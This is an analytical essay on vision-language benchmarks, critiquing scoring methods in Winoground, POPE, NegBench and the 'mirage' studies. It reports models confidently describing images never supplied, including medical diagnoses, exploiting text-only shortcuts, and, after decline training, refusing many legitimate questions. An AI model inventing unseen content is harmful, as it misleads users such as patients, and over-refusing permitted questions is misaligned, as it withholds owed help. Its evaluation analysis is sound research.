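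These estimates assume that all sets are equally hard. If each model instead answered some sets perfectly and the rest at random, the expected GroupScores would be 45% for SigLIP and 86% for GPT-4.1. SigLIP's actual score is far below both of its estimates, so the case that it has a hidden ability is strong. The case is uncertain for GPT-4.1, whose actual score is between its two estimates.

### What the pairing gives away

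GroupMatch relies on the two pictures and two captions matching one to one, information that models rarely have in ordinary use. Someone who searches a photo library with Caption 1 from the example would get Picture 2, the wrong one. The search engine couldn't correct this by matching Picture 2 to the other caption, because it doesn't have that caption.

GroupScore is closer to that use, but it also depends on the set. It doesn't test whether a score is high enough to accept a caption on its own. NaturalBench's ordinary group score does test this, because the model answers each question separately with a fixed threshold. I think GroupMatch better measures whether a model detects any difference, while the stricter scores better predict whether it will act on that difference.

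Zhu and colleagues add that the hidden ability can also be made to show on the old measure, by turning a correct GroupMatch into a correct GroupScore. Their procedure picks the pairing with the higher total score and trains the model on it until the model's scores also satisfy GroupScore. But this would also raise the GroupScore of a model with random scores from 1/6 to 1/2 without improving its ability, so a higher GroupScore after this training is not evidence of greater ability.

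The paper also says that GPT-4.1 is the first model to surpass estimated human performance on Winoground. It compares the model's 91.38% under GroupMatch with the human score of 85.5% under GroupScore, where GPT-4.1 scored 69.75%. People would also score at least 85.5% under GroupMatch, since any set that passes GroupScore also passes GroupMatch.

At least one human failure would become a success if we compared the total scores of the two possible pairings. All ten crowd workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, and a tie counts as a failure under GroupScore. They preferred the right picture for the other caption, "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass", so the correct pairing has the higher total. We would need to rescore all the human answers this way before saying that GPT-4.1 did better than people.

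### Training on the test set

Zhu and colleagues also developed an algorithm they call test-time matching. The model first picks a pairing for every set in the test. The algorithm keeps only the sets where one pairing outscores the other by a wide margin, usually 15% to 30% of them at the start, and trains the model as if those pairings were correct. It then lowers the required margin and repeats these steps until it includes nearly every set.

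This method raised SigLIP-B16's score from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground. On MMVP-VLM, another benchmark of paired pictures, the model rose from 81.5% to 89.4%, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1's 88.5%, though GPT-4.1 had not been trained with the method. The method also helped on SugarCrepe, where each set has only one picture and GroupMatch makes no difference.

The algorithm trains on the test's own pictures and captions, though without the correct answers. The resulting scores measure a model adapted to that test and are weak evidence of how the original would do on a new picture. On SugarCrepe, if most of the pairings to which the model assigns high confidence are correct, training on them could also teach it what true captions tend to look like, including the cues that blind models exploited.

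The researchers also removed the grouping into sets and had SigLIP-B16 match all of Winoground's pictures with all of its captions at once. It got 44% right, which they present as a large improvement on its GroupScore of 10.25%. But a model that identified which set each picture came from, and then chose at random between that set's two captions, would get about 50%. The 44% is therefore weak evidence that SigLIP understood word order.

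### Generated pictures as negatives

Finding two real photographs that differ in the right way is slow, so newer benchmarks use a generated picture as the second one. Miranda and colleagues built BiVLC by adding pictures to SugarCrepe. An image generator drew four pictures for each false caption, and annotators chose the best one or rejected all four. Other annotators then removed sets in which the new picture also fitted the original caption. These two rounds of checks removed 61% of the sets and left 2,933.

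The extra picture makes it possible to test the other direction, choosing a picture for a caption. People did about equally well in both directions, but most models did not:

| | SugarCrepe | Right captions for both pictures | Right pictures for both captions | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 90.4% | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| CLIP | 76.6% | 75.8% | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| CLIP trained on COCO | 84.7% | 82.8% | 63.9% | 61.0% |
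| CLIP trained on false captions | 93.4% | 78.2% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| CLIP trained on false captions and their pictures | 89.4% | 88.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Open CapPa | 90.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 42.0% |

Training on false captions written by a language model gave CLIP the best SugarCrepe score of these models, but a lower BiVLC group score than ordinary training on COCO. Open CapPa, which generates captions, ranked second on SugarCrepe and last on BiVLC. Miranda and colleagues attribute this to its preference for likely sentences, which can help when a caption is always false but not when the same caption is true of another image.

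In BiVLC, one picture in every set is a photograph and the other is generated. To test whether a model could use this difference to match pictures with captions, the researchers trained two detectors to recognise generated pictures and captions. Both identified the pictures perfectly but were right about only 57% and 61% of the captions. Matching each picture with the caption more likely to have the same origin gave group scores of 20% and 26%, not far above the chance level of 17%.

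The shortcut works much better for choosing captions than for choosing pictures. The better detector chose the right captions for both pictures in 75% of sets, about as often as CLIP, without considering what the pictures showed. It also scored 78% on SugarCrepe. A model better at recognising machine-written captions could do well at both tasks, so the low group scores show only that the shortcut works poorly for detectors as weak as these.

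*VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) made the two pictures more alike by changing only one thing: an object, an attribute, the number of objects or their positions. To change an object or attribute, an image generator repainted part of a real photograph. For changes in number or position, the original picture was also generated. Automatic checks removed 75% of the edited pictures. Only 26% of the rest passed the first human check, and the others failed mostly because they looked unnatural. After three more checks, 2,084 sets remained.

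These are the group scores for each kind of change:

| | Object | Attribute | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 77% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 47% | 68% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 78% | 58% | 1% | 18% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

GPT-4o beat people on objects and attributes but was far behind on positions and numbers. An overall score would have hidden this. CLIP's 1% on positions is so far below chance that it must have been strongly biased toward certain pictures or captions. For some models that answer in words, part of the difficulty is handling two pictures at once. LLaVA-1.6 chose the right captions for both pictures in 92% of the position sets but the right pictures in only 8%, and the researchers had to join the two pictures into one image for it.

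The human checks show that the pictures look natural to people, but a model might still detect the editing. This matters most for edits that change the number of objects, because those edits always removed objects. A model that detected traces of the removal could match the edited picture with the smaller number without counting.

Training results give some reason for concern that gains on VisMin do not always carry over to other benchmarks. Awal and colleagues trained Idefics2, a model that answers in words, on 64,392 examples made by the same process as VisMin's but without the human checks. Its average group score on VisMin rose from 47% to 82%, and its group score on positions rose from 5% to 69%. Its score on Winoground stayed at 22.5%, but its score on EqBen, another benchmark of paired pictures, rose from 26% to 49%, so it learned more than how to recognise VisMin's editing.

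Better image editors have since made such pairs easier to produce. *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a recent Google image model to make about 13,800 edits. Automatic checks removed only 12.5%, and two annotators who rated every remaining pair removed about 15% of those. These rates are only roughly comparable with VisMin's because the criteria differ. The task also differs, as the tested model has to describe the change and mark its location in both pictures. Every pair contains a change, so MinCU cannot show whether a model would invent one when the pictures are identical.

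### Do these tests still separate the leading models?

The most recent scores for leading models on both benchmarks appear to be from 2025. On NaturalBench, the scores of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o spanned 8 points, and all were well below the human score. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap to the human score has probably narrowed, but without their scores we can't say whether the benchmark still distinguishes between them.

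In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 smaller open models on NaturalBench and found single-question accuracies from 64% to 80%. Some newer versions scored lower than their predecessors. InternVL-3.5 scored 71%, compared with 80% for InternVL-3.0, and Qwen3-VL scored 76%, compared with 79% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Winoground is less useful for close comparisons. With 400 sets, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, and some of the sets are doubtful. GPT-4.1 was 30 points below the maximum on GroupScore but fewer than nine below it on GroupMatch. GroupMatch also needs a numerical score for each pair. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate that score, so outsiders may be unable to apply GroupMatch to some of the models they most want to compare.

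Tests with opposite correct answers can still expose large weaknesses in models newer than GPT-4.1. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) compares cases where a physical quantity stays the same with cases where it changes. GPT-5 scored 91% on the first and 36% on the second, while people scored over 98% on both.

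## Questions about absent objects and missing images

The simplest negatives need no editing. The question "Is there a fork in the image?" sounds normal for a photograph of a dinner table, even when there is no fork and the right answer is no. A model that guesses from the type of scene, without checking the table, will get it wrong. Some researchers have gone further and asked about pictures they never supplied.

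### Which absent objects to ask about

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built the standard test of this kind, POPE. They took 500 photographs from COCO and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. COCO's annotators had looked for 80 kinds of object, so POPE treats anything they did not mark as absent. Its three versions differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

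- **Random:** any three absent objects.
- **Popular:** the three absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

For the dinner table, the random version might ask about a zebra, which a model can rule out from the type of scene. The adversarial version might ask about a fork. Adversarial questions are the matched kind, because a fork fits the scene as well as the objects that are there, and only its absence makes the answer no.

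The table shows how four models of 2023 did. The rejection rates follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Present objects accepted | Random absent objects rejected | Popular absent objects rejected | Adversarial absent objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 84% | 69% | 55% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 83% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| LLaVA | 100% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

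InstructBLIP looks fairly reliable when asked about random objects, but when the objects suit the scene, it says that almost half of the absent ones are present. The researchers chose the objects that models were most likely to invent, so this is not an everyday error rate. In an earlier experiment, roughly half of the objects that four models invented in captions were among the ten most common in COCO.

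LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question, which Li and colleagues also present as evidence that POPE is stable under rewording. But LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of questions under the original wording, and always answering yes gives an F1 of 66.7, so its score could hardly have changed as long as it kept answering yes.

The popular version also has a shortcut, because its questions about absent objects name only very common ones. The answer to a question about a less common object, such as a toaster, must therefore be yes. A model trained on such questions could learn this without seeing any pictures.

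### Labels that reward saying yes

POPE is only as accurate as COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 pictures. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. The ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

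A wrong "yes" label penalises a model for correctly saying no, so the errors favoured models that said yes readily. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. These are five of them:

| Model | Share of yes answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
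| Ovis2-4B | 46% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52% | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

The two InternVL models swapped places although they were about equally good at telling present objects from absent ones. Their d′ was 2.6 and 2.7 with the old labels, and 3.4 and 3.3 with the new ones. The new labels mainly changed which threshold for saying yes gave a higher F1 score.

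On the random version, most models' false positives nearly doubled after the correction. Correcting COCO's mistakes had turned the parsley and the scooter into well-matched negatives, which are much harder to reject than a zebra at a dinner table.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a model's first answer is reliable enough to keep. Of the answers the system kept, 234 were wrong by POPE's labels. By RePOPE's labels, 137 of those are right, and another 41 answer questions that RePOPE drops as ambiguous, which leaves 56 clear errors.

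### Removing the object from the picture

Unlike POPE, which changes only the question, *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) kept the question and damaged the picture. The researchers first deleted 75% of the image tokens, the pieces of the picture that reach the language model, and two models lost only about 3 points of accuracy on POPE. Each remaining token may already contain information from other parts of the picture, so they also altered the pictures themselves.

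Blacking out three quarters of each picture lowered the accuracy of seven models from 94–98% to 76–81%. The paper takes this as evidence that accuracy is insensitive to severe damage, which seems too strong. Guessing scores 50%, so Qwen3-VL-32B's fall from 96% to 81% removed a third of its margin over guessing. Mixing in heavy noise lowered its accuracy to 60%. People might also recognise many objects from a quarter of a photograph, so a modest drop does not mean that a model is ignoring the image.

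Without pictures, six of the seven models scored 50% or 51% on POPE, and Gemma-3-12B scored 57%. These models therefore needed the pictures to do well, even if a trained model might learn something from the questions.

The more informative experiments removed only the object in question. The table shows how often models still said that it was there.

| Model | Original picture | Object blacked out | Whole box around it blacked out | Object replaced by another |
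|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Blacking out the exact shape of a baseball glove leaves a glove-shaped hole, and a black box over a fielder's hand could be hiding a glove, so yes is a reasonable guess in both cases when a model is asked whether there is a glove. Replacing the glove with an unrelated object makes a true matched negative, because the scene still suggests a glove but the picture shows something else in its place. All the models answered yes much less often after this replacement, so they did use that part of the picture. They were still wrong in at least a quarter of cases, unless some of the edited pictures contained a second, unnoticed glove.

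Lan and colleagues also offered "unknown" as a third answer. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the very noisy pictures, but never when there was no picture.

### Ignoring the word "not"

Models may tend to answer yes partly because captions mostly describe what is in a picture and seldom what is missing. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and related models with multiple-choice captions from a benchmark called NegBench. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption described what the picture included, but 3% of the time when it described what the picture did not include. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Given a picture of a cat, such a model tends to prefer "This image does not include a cat" because the caption mentions a cat.

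The NegBench results are only indirect evidence about POPE, whose questions contain no "not". Models such as LLaVA also use only CLIP's image encoder, whereas NegBench mainly exposes a failure to process text. The failures on the two benchmarks may both come from the training captions, but NegBench does not test that.

### Pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures that did not exist. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories. They sent each question as plain text, without saying that a picture was missing. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages, the paper's word for descriptions of something the model was never shown.

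All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Rates were lower in the companies' own apps than through the programming interfaces the researchers used.

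The medical examples are the most worrying, since an upload can fail without anyone noticing. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, and it reported diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. However, the prompts falsely stated that an image was attached. The results show what happens when a system gives the model false information, which can occur in practice, but they are weak evidence of what happens when a patient forgets to attach a photo.

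Phantom-0 has the opposite weakness to a positive-only benchmark. Every item is missing its image, so a model that always replied "I can't see an image" would get a perfect score. A fair test also has to include items with real images.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used such a mixture to test 14 models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each question came with the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of another kind, or a black picture. The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, but it divides by all the items, including the quarter that had the right picture, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Dividing by the other three quarters gives rates of 76% to 100%, which means even the best model answered most of the questions it should have declined.

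How to count mirages is less settled than these figures suggest. A judge given only the reply cannot tell whether a model reasonably described a wrong picture it was shown or made up the picture the question asked about. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model as the judge, with the Phantom-0 instructions, and found that only about 48% of the replies it flagged were mirages by human judgement. Their sample included wrong pictures and Phantom-0 has none, so the overcount on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

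### How much of a score survives without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six established benchmarks and defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

Without images, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. The paper also reports that, in every case, a model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy it gained from them.

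Neither figure accounts for guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions, so a coin flip scores 50% and pictures can add at most another 50 points. A model could therefore satisfy the paper's comparison on this benchmark without using any cue in the text. A model that scored 70% with pictures and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 71% (50/70).

The paper gives enough detail on three multiple-choice benchmarks to correct for this. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MicroVQA covers microscopy. The last column shows how much of each model's margin over guessing remained, with the guessing rate based on the number of options the paper reports for each benchmark.

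| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
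| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |

The corrected figures are lower but still large. They also contradict the claim about every case, because pictures added more than half of Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the two medical and biological benchmarks. The counts may come from a separate run. On all three tests, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro with pictures and worse without them, as we would hope from a newer model.

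A model can also score well without images for legitimate reasons. Some medical questions include a written case history, and a doctor could often guess the diagnosis from that alone. High scores without images are harder to justify on MMMU-Pro, which had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. As with SugarCrepe's captions, filtering with one set of models did not prevent later models from succeeding without the images.

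### Training a model on the questions alone

A model can do well without the images by using extensive knowledge of the subject or patterns in the questions that reveal the answers. Training a text-only model on a benchmark's own questions helps distinguish these two explanations.

ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters, which cannot process images, on 100,000 of the questions and answers. On test questions it had not seen, the model outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

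The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, cites this top rank as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The test is certainly flawed, but the result is weak evidence about whether other models can read X-rays. The winner was built to exploit this one set of questions and, unlike the radiologists, had trained on 100,000 examples of how the test's right and wrong answers are phrased.

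ReXVQA comes with a large training set, which most benchmarks lack. For benchmarks without one, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use cross-validation in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. Comparing this score with the same model's score before training separates the effect of earlier training from the effect of training on the benchmark.

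| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns that are easy to find. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether books or another object is closer, and the answer is books in 60 of them.

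On MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, the small model learned almost nothing from the other questions. But GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without pictures, probably by using knowledge from its original training. An ordinary test without pictures would have missed most of VSI-Bench's problem. The untrained model scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

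### Telling the model that the picture is missing

Researchers often run the test without pictures by telling the model there is no picture and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the picture out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told the picture was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate in 23 of 30 subjects when it wasn't told, and less accurate in five.

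They conclude that the model works in two ways, reasoning cautiously from the question when it guesses openly and also picking up hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if a picture were there. That is possible, but a model that guesses openly might also make less effort, and the extra instruction changed the task by asking for a reason. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism.

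Either way, a score from open guessing can understate how much of a benchmark a model can answer without images. A score from a prompt that omits the benchmark's name can too, since including the name raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to repair a benchmark for comparing a particular group of models, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without pictures, and without mentioning that they are missing.
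2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, and remove the further questions it gets right.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, with pictures.

They applied it to three models without the optional step. It removed between 74% and 77% of each benchmark, and most scores fell:

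| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

B-Clean keeps only the questions that each model got wrong without the picture, so the new scores don't measure the models' true visual ability. A model that ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers would now score zero. A model that uses the pictures will still rely partly on the text, which led it to wrong answers on these questions before. This is how GPT-5.1 can score 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% that guessing among five options would normally get.

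B-Clean also removes good questions when a model happens to guess correctly. If three models guessed at random and independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, or 58% with four options. B-Clean would therefore remove about half the questions from a benchmark with no flawed questions.

The rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only between second and third place. On MMMU-Pro, the new order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on about five questions out of 428. The disappearance of GPT-5.1's 8-point lead is a more solid finding.

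Brown and colleagues controlled for luck better by comparing their pruning with randomly removing the same number of questions. They used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model trained on similar questions, this widened the gap between scores with and without vision from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions they removed.

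### Did the model look when it could?

A correct answer without the picture proves only that the model can answer that question without it. The model may still use its whole input when it has it, as Srikanth and Rudinger found with text, and the published counts show that the leading models do use pictures. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 1,401 MMMU-Pro questions correctly with pictures and 772 without. It therefore answered at least 629 questions, more than a third of the benchmark, correctly only when it had the picture, and luck can explain only some of those. For questions it got right both times, the scores don't show whether it used the picture. To find out, a tester would have to swap in a picture that makes a different answer correct.

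Ahmed and colleagues explain why training may give a model little reason to look. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. Training penalises a model for uncertainty about the right answer, and the best possible model that ignores pictures has a higher average penalty than the best model overall by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H is the uncertainty of the answer, and I is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If the answer to a question is yes 97.5% of the time, the picture can add at most 0.17 bits. If the question comes with two pictures that have opposite answers, as in VQA v2, the picture adds a full bit. Matched pairs therefore increase the reward for using the picture during training and reveal a model's failure to use it during testing.

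Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it had relied on the picture. Nobody can observe this directly, so they labelled each response by what the model did without the picture. The response was mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it responded that the picture was needed. They reworded questions until different wordings of the same question, with the same picture, produced both labels. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the label from the model's activity when the picture was present.

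On VQA-RAD, the probes were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for another, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only the response text scored 62% and 59%. On the other two benchmarks, the probes' lead was sometimes tiny, such as 68% against 67%. A second kind of probe reached 97% on VQA-RAD, but it used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture. That difference includes activity recorded while the model was generating a statement that it couldn't see anything, and that statement determines the label.

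The labels are also doubtful because a model can use a picture when it has one and still give the same answer without it, as with Sadanandan and Behzadan's blank X-rays. The probes may therefore detect how predictable an answer is from the question. The paper hypothesizes that some mirages come from patterns in the text and others from a false internal image.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They showed models each training question four times: with its own picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind, and a wrong picture of another kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Across 10 open models, the share of blank or wrong pictures that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

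The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, show where the improvement came from. The d′ columns, which count a mirage as a wrong "yes", measure how well the model distinguished each kind of bad picture from the right one.

| Picture | Mirages before | Mirages after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 74% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, another kind | 24% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
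| Wrong, same kind | 38% | 24% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The model learned to recognise blank pictures. With matched negatives, which are wrong pictures of the same kind, it produced fewer mirages mainly because it declined more often overall. It refused 15% of questions with the right picture, up from 3%. Averaging over runs with different thresholds lowers d′ slightly, so the model may not have become worse at spotting these wrong pictures, but there is no sign that it improved. After a second training run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 3%, but the model refused 44% of the questions it should have answered.

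Training only on questions with their own pictures raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 96% on a smaller test, presumably because every training example rewarded an answer. Adding wrong pictures chosen at random worked as well as adding ones chosen by kind.

Real pictures are more often damaged than missing, and a model may detect some kinds of damage but not others. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) reports tests of MedGemma, a medical model, on damaged versions of images it had originally judged correctly. At the level of damage where its performance on eye photographs broke down, it still gave a diagnosis for 16% of the blurred pictures and 65% of the noisy ones. It almost never declined to diagnose skin photographs with either kind of damage.
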